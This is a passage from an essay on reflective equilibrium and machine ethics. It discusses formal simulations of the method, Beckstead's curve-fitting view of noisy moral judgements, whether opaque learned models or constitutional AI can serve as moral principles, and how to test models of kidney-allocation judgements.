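The weights are in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The step-by-step process reaches the better position both when faithfulness has a weight of 0.1 and when it has a weight of 0.7. With the first set of weights, it adopts Years, which contradicts the judgement about B, and then gives up that judgement. With the second, it adopts the two narrower principles and can keep the judgement. Faithfulness depends only on the commitments, so it has no direct influence on the choice of theory. Its weight still affects that choice because the weights add up to 1, so a participant who gives more weight to faithfulness has less left for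 systematicity.

The process doesn't always find the best position. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, Years alone would again score highest, but the first step favours the two narrower principles because they fit the initial verdicts better. The participant then adjusts the commitments to fit those principles and never gets back to Years.

Beisbart and colleagues checked how common this is. Of 500 runs with random starting commitments, also with seven sentences, 95% ended in a position with the highest possible score. Of another 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. About three-quarters of these positions in the first set and 65% in the second were full equilibria, in which the commitments match the theory's consequences exactly.

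A judgement with no connection to the others tends to disappear in these simulations, because a theory needs an extra principle to account for it. This is reasonable for an isolated hunch, but the model treats every commitment as equally firm. A fixed point about racial discrimination would be no better protected than the verdict on B. Weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, according to Beisbart and colleagues, who say they left them out to keep the model simple. Anyone applying such a model to real moral judgements would have to include them.

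Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In this model, how conservative it is depends on the weights, as the example suggests. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the complaint by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures across 11,250 set-ups. One procedure only tidies up the initial commitments, and the other drops a random commitment when they are inconsistent and otherwise leaves them alone. For some weights the model did significantly better than both, mostly when account and systematicity had high weights. So the method can move people away from a bad starting point if they give enough weight to having a good theory.

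### Whether people end up in the same place

Researchers have since run Beisbart and colleagues' model with many pairs of starting points to test whether reflection brings two careful people closer when their initial judgements differ, for example about kidneys. When each starting point in a pair led to exactly one equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same only about a quarter of the time. But the pair's final commitments were compatible more than four times as often as their initial ones. Hundreds of starting points typically led to only about twenty equilibria. Even so, for every sentence, some starting point led to accepting it and another led to rejecting it.

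A rival simulation gives less reason for optimism. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023), ten simulated people considered cases one at a time, much as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each person's rule consisted of a typical case and a tolerance for how far other cases could differ from it. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, the person could, for example, change the typical case, change the tolerance or put the case off. When the ten began with different rules, they reached almost ten different equilibria. When they began with the same rule, they still tended to drift apart, and they drifted further if they had intuitions about more cases.

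This is surprising, since we would expect more evidence to produce more agreement. It happens because every conflict between a rule and an intuition forces a choice about what to change, and the effects of these choices accumulate. The simulated people agreed well only if they also shared a strategy for resolving conflicts, agreed on which features mattered most, and saw the cases in the same order. They never talked to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that discussion would have helped, which seems likely.

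The two simulations probably differ because the simulated people in the first see every sentence at once and are rewarded for having a simple theory, which rules out many positions, while those in the second see one case at a time and get no such reward. Neither gives a reliable estimate for real people. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the first model and drew no general conclusion about its performance because the results depended heavily on the number of sentences and the weights.

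The result about order matters for collecting labels. Two panels could reflect on the same kidney cases in different orders and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. A model that matches one panel's verdicts would then fail when tested against the other's. Giving the cases to several panels in different orders would show how often this happens.

### Curve fitting and noisy judgements

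The formal model does not allow for the possibility that a judgement is mistaken. Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, makes that possibility central by comparing moral theory to fitting a curve. A scientist plots some measurements and wants a line that describes the true values. A sufficiently wiggly curve will pass through every point, but it usually predicts new points badly because it also fits the measurement errors, a problem called overfitting. A straight line that slightly misses most of the points may be much closer to the truth.

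Beckstead argues that moral judgements are like measured points and moral theories are like the curves fitted to them. He treats choosing a theory as literally the same problem as fitting a curve, using an idea he credits largely to the economist Robin Hanson. A theory's probability depends on how plausible it was beforehand, which depends partly on its simplicity, and on how well it explains the judgements, given how often people make mistakes. The more often they make mistakes, the less it matters that a theory contradicts some of their judgements.

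A calculation shows how this works. Take a simple theory and a complicated one that fits all of somebody's verdicts. The simple theory contradicts k of the verdicts. Suppose that it was R times as plausible to begin with, that each verdict is mistaken with probability ε, and that the mistakes are independent. The odds in favour of the simple theory are now

R · [ε / (1 − ε)]^k

If R is 20, the simple theory remains the more probable one as long as it contradicts no more than this many verdicts:

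| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | Verdicts the simple theory may overrule |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 40% | 7 |

This also gives a clearer meaning to provisional fixed points. If we give racial discrimination a one in 1,000 chance of being just, a simple theory that permits it falls from 20 times as plausible as its rival to about 50 times less plausible. A fixed point is then a judgement with a very low chance of error, and it needs no special rule to protect it. A strong enough case could still overturn it, as Rawls wanted.

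For kidney choices, how often people waver gives a rough starting value for ε. On Boerstler and colleagues' divisive pairs, 14% of answers were unusual, which would be enough to let the simple theory overrule one verdict. But a researcher can remove most of this noise by asking each person several times and using their usual answer. After that, wavering does little to justify a theory or model that contradicts what the person says.

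Beckstead thinks the remaining error is large. His evidence includes past societies' acceptance of practices that now seem absurd, experiments on bias, and proofs that some widely shared moral convictions contradict each other. He concludes that people should judge a theory by whole classes of cases and not reject it over a few counterexamples. He also thinks they should be especially suspicious of any judgement that fits a known pattern of bias, even if they feel sure that bias didn't produce it.

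The argument is strongest for random errors. Most of the errors in Beckstead's evidence are systematic, and those cause two kinds of trouble.

First, mistakes with a common cause are not independent. As with Knight's hesitant judgements, verdicts that all come from a fondness for children count for little more than one verdict, so a simple theory may overrule more of them than the table suggests. But if people judge ten cases out of loyalty to their own group, the simple theory "our group comes first" will fit all ten, and preferring simple theories that fit well will then favour the prejudice.

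Second, Beckstead needs a more reliable alternative. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, by Jaime Sevilla, reports his advice to rely more on prior plausibility when systematic errors are of unknown size or direction. But prior plausibility depends partly on the same people's hunches, and Beckstead himself says that judgements about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe. In a slave-owning society, the idea that some people are natural masters would have seemed plausible beforehand and fitted people's verdicts. The argument gives such a society a reason to doubt its beliefs but no way to tell which to doubt most.

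Knowing something about the error in a judgement helps researchers correct it. For example, if a judgement is harsher whenever a certain case comes first, they can estimate the effect and adjust for it. Without such knowledge, the curve-fitting argument supports lower confidence overall, but not replacing the judgement with whatever the simplest theory implies.

It also does not transfer easily to learned models. Scientists measure a curve's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters, so a choice model with eight weights is simple in Beckstead's sense, but Delphi, with 11 billion parameters, is not. A large network can still avoid fitting noise if it has enough data, as the Moral Machine network did, but it reproduces the errors that most of its labellers share. High accuracy therefore supports trusting the network over a participant who made a slip, but gives much less support for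 trusting it over one who has a reason for disagreeing with everyone else.

### Whether an opaque model can be a principle

In reflective equilibrium, principles are supposed to explain judgements and extend them to new cases. A learned model extends them, but it is less clear that it explains them.

A network would do very well as a moral theory under the formal model's definitions. The single sentence "whatever this network outputs is right" implies a verdict on every case, so as a theory with one principle it gets the maximum score for systematicity. If the network reproduces a participant's verdicts, the score for account is also close to 1. This is clearly the wrong result, because the participant can't state the supposedly perfect theory. Beisbart and colleagues identify two features of their model that allow such results. It counts principles regardless of how complicated each one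 is, and it treats a commitment as accounted for whenever the theory implies it, although explaining a commitment may take more than implying it. They suggest excluding overcomplicated principles from the set of sentences from the start, which would rule out the network.

Rawls also required that "we know to what principles our judgments conform", which is why he called the equilibrium reflective. Someone whose verdicts match an opaque network may have reached a kind of equilibrium, but they don't know what principles their judgements conform to. Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that the method's main value may lie in helping people understand morality and justify their convictions to others. If so, the network leaves out the most useful part. A hospital that turned down patient B would have to explain why, and saying that the network ranked A higher would give B no reasons to dispute.

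The philosopher Jonathan Dancy suggested that people could learn and reason about morality without principles, and that neural networks might help to show how. Marcello Guarini explored this idea in an early experiment, *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), by training a small network to sort cases of killing and letting die into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Guarini concluded that some sorting of this kind may be possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases they have already judged.

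A researcher can revise a network's verdict on A and B by changing the label to A and training the network again. Its verdicts on some other cases will change too, but nobody has decided which ones should. A participant who revises the same judgement because they now think that counting children is unfair to childless people can use that principle to help work out which other judgements to revise. They should reconsider the case of the grandmother who is bringing up two grandchildren, for example, but not a choice between two childless patients.

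One possible reply is that reflective equilibrium doesn't need principles. The index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* defines it as a state in which judgements at all levels of generality are in line on due reflection. François Schroeter describes a method inspired by Socrates, in which people make vague moral ideas precise, notice conflicts between them and revise some, without building a theory. An opaque model could help by searching thousands of a participant's verdicts for two that seem to conflict. The participant can then decide whether they do, explain why, and choose which one to change.

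*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more ambitious framework, which would derive principles through a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the search for coherence between considered judgements and governing principles. The framework aims both to help engineers build ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgement in computational terms. These aims should often support each other, but they conflict over whether to revise some judgements. If people favour patients of their own nationality, a good description of their judgement has to include that preference, while a hospital's system should probably leave it out. Someone has to decide when to stop describing people's judgements and start correcting them.

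Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, puts the principles outside the network and concentrates on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Brophy compares this to wide reflective equilibrium. In both, people begin with messy judgements, filter them, propose principles, test the results and try again. The main difference is that in constitutional AI the judgements can't change the constitution, and only the answers adjust. Under Brophy's proposal, the constitution would also have to change if it kept producing verdicts that people reject after reflection.

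This proposal is sensible, and it avoids treating an opaque network as a principle, because anyone can read a constitution. But the network is still opaque, which Brophy lists among the limits of the comparison, along with its lack of consciousness and emotion. When a model trained on a constitution gives a bad verdict, the principles may be wrong, or the model may have misapplied or ignored them. Only a fault in the principles is a reason to revise the constitution. A participant who rejects their own principle has the same problem to a lesser degree, since they can at least try to work out for themselves what the principle implies.

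The same test could help with any learned model. Researchers can write down the principle that the model seems to follow, work out the principle's consequences without the model, and see whether people accept them on reflection. If people do, the principle can count against a judgement such as the one about B, and the argument no longer depends on the model.

### Different equilibria and the charge of emptiness

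The simulations support the old objection that reflective equilibrium leads to relativism. If two people follow the method perfectly and reach opposite conclusions about A and B, it is hard to see how both could be objectively justified.

T. M. Scanlon replies that we can accept that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting their principles, or even thinking that they are justified in holding them. He thinks we should find out where their reasoning diverged from ours. Perhaps they began with a different judgement or never considered a certain principle, and one of us will want to reconsider. If we still find nothing wrong with either line of reasoning, the two views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism. Brophy argues similarly about language models that competing equilibria can differ in scope, simplicity, explanatory power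 and fit with the facts, as scientific theories do, and that some reasonable disagreement may be good.

One person can also reach different equilibria at different times. Rawls admitted this and set the question aside. Carl Knight argues that this variation is compatible with objective moral facts, because a belief can become better justified while the facts stay the same.

These replies seem adequate as a defence of the method, but they don't provide a single set of correct answers. A researcher who wants to test a model against reflective judgements has to say whose, and may need to accept more than one verdict on a case. Rawls's later work offers some help with policy, since he hoped that people with different moral outlooks would each find their own reasons to accept the same political principles. Patients, nurses and philosophers might likewise agree on a rule for allocating kidneys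 without agreeing on why it is right. Savulescu and colleagues' collective reflective equilibrium has a similar practical aim. A model could then fairly be tested against the rule, as long as nobody treated its score as evidence about why the rule is right.

Singer raised the other objection, that the method is empty. Joseph Raz complained that it only leads back to the usual philosophical arguments. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's scheme for classifying versions of the method produces 256, which may seem to confirm that the method is empty.

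Scanlon concedes that wide reflective equilibrium absorbs rival methods, because any argument can enter it. But he says that his ban on favouring or excluding a class of considered judgements in advance still gives the method some content. Several philosophers hold views that conflict with this ban, including Brandt, who wanted to justify moral views by other means.

That answer is fair for someone working out what to believe, but much less satisfactory for someone testing a model. If the researcher may revise either the model or the judgement whenever they disagree, and nothing settles which, a researcher who likes the model can explain away every failure as a judgement in need of revision. One who dislikes the model can refuse every revision, and both could say they were following the method.

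The formal model removes this freedom only after somebody has chosen the weights. Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose. They leave the question open, but note that free choice would make the method's advice seem rather arbitrary. In the example above, who got the kidney depended on whether faithfulness was given a weight of 0.1 or 0.7.

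Before they see the model's verdicts, researchers can at least decide which judgements they are willing to revise. They could publish a short list of judgements that they will not revise in response to any model, such as the judgement that a hospital must not rank patients by race. For the rest, they could say what kind of argument would change a label and who has to be convinced by it. People may object to the list, but the researchers will have stated their moral position openly.
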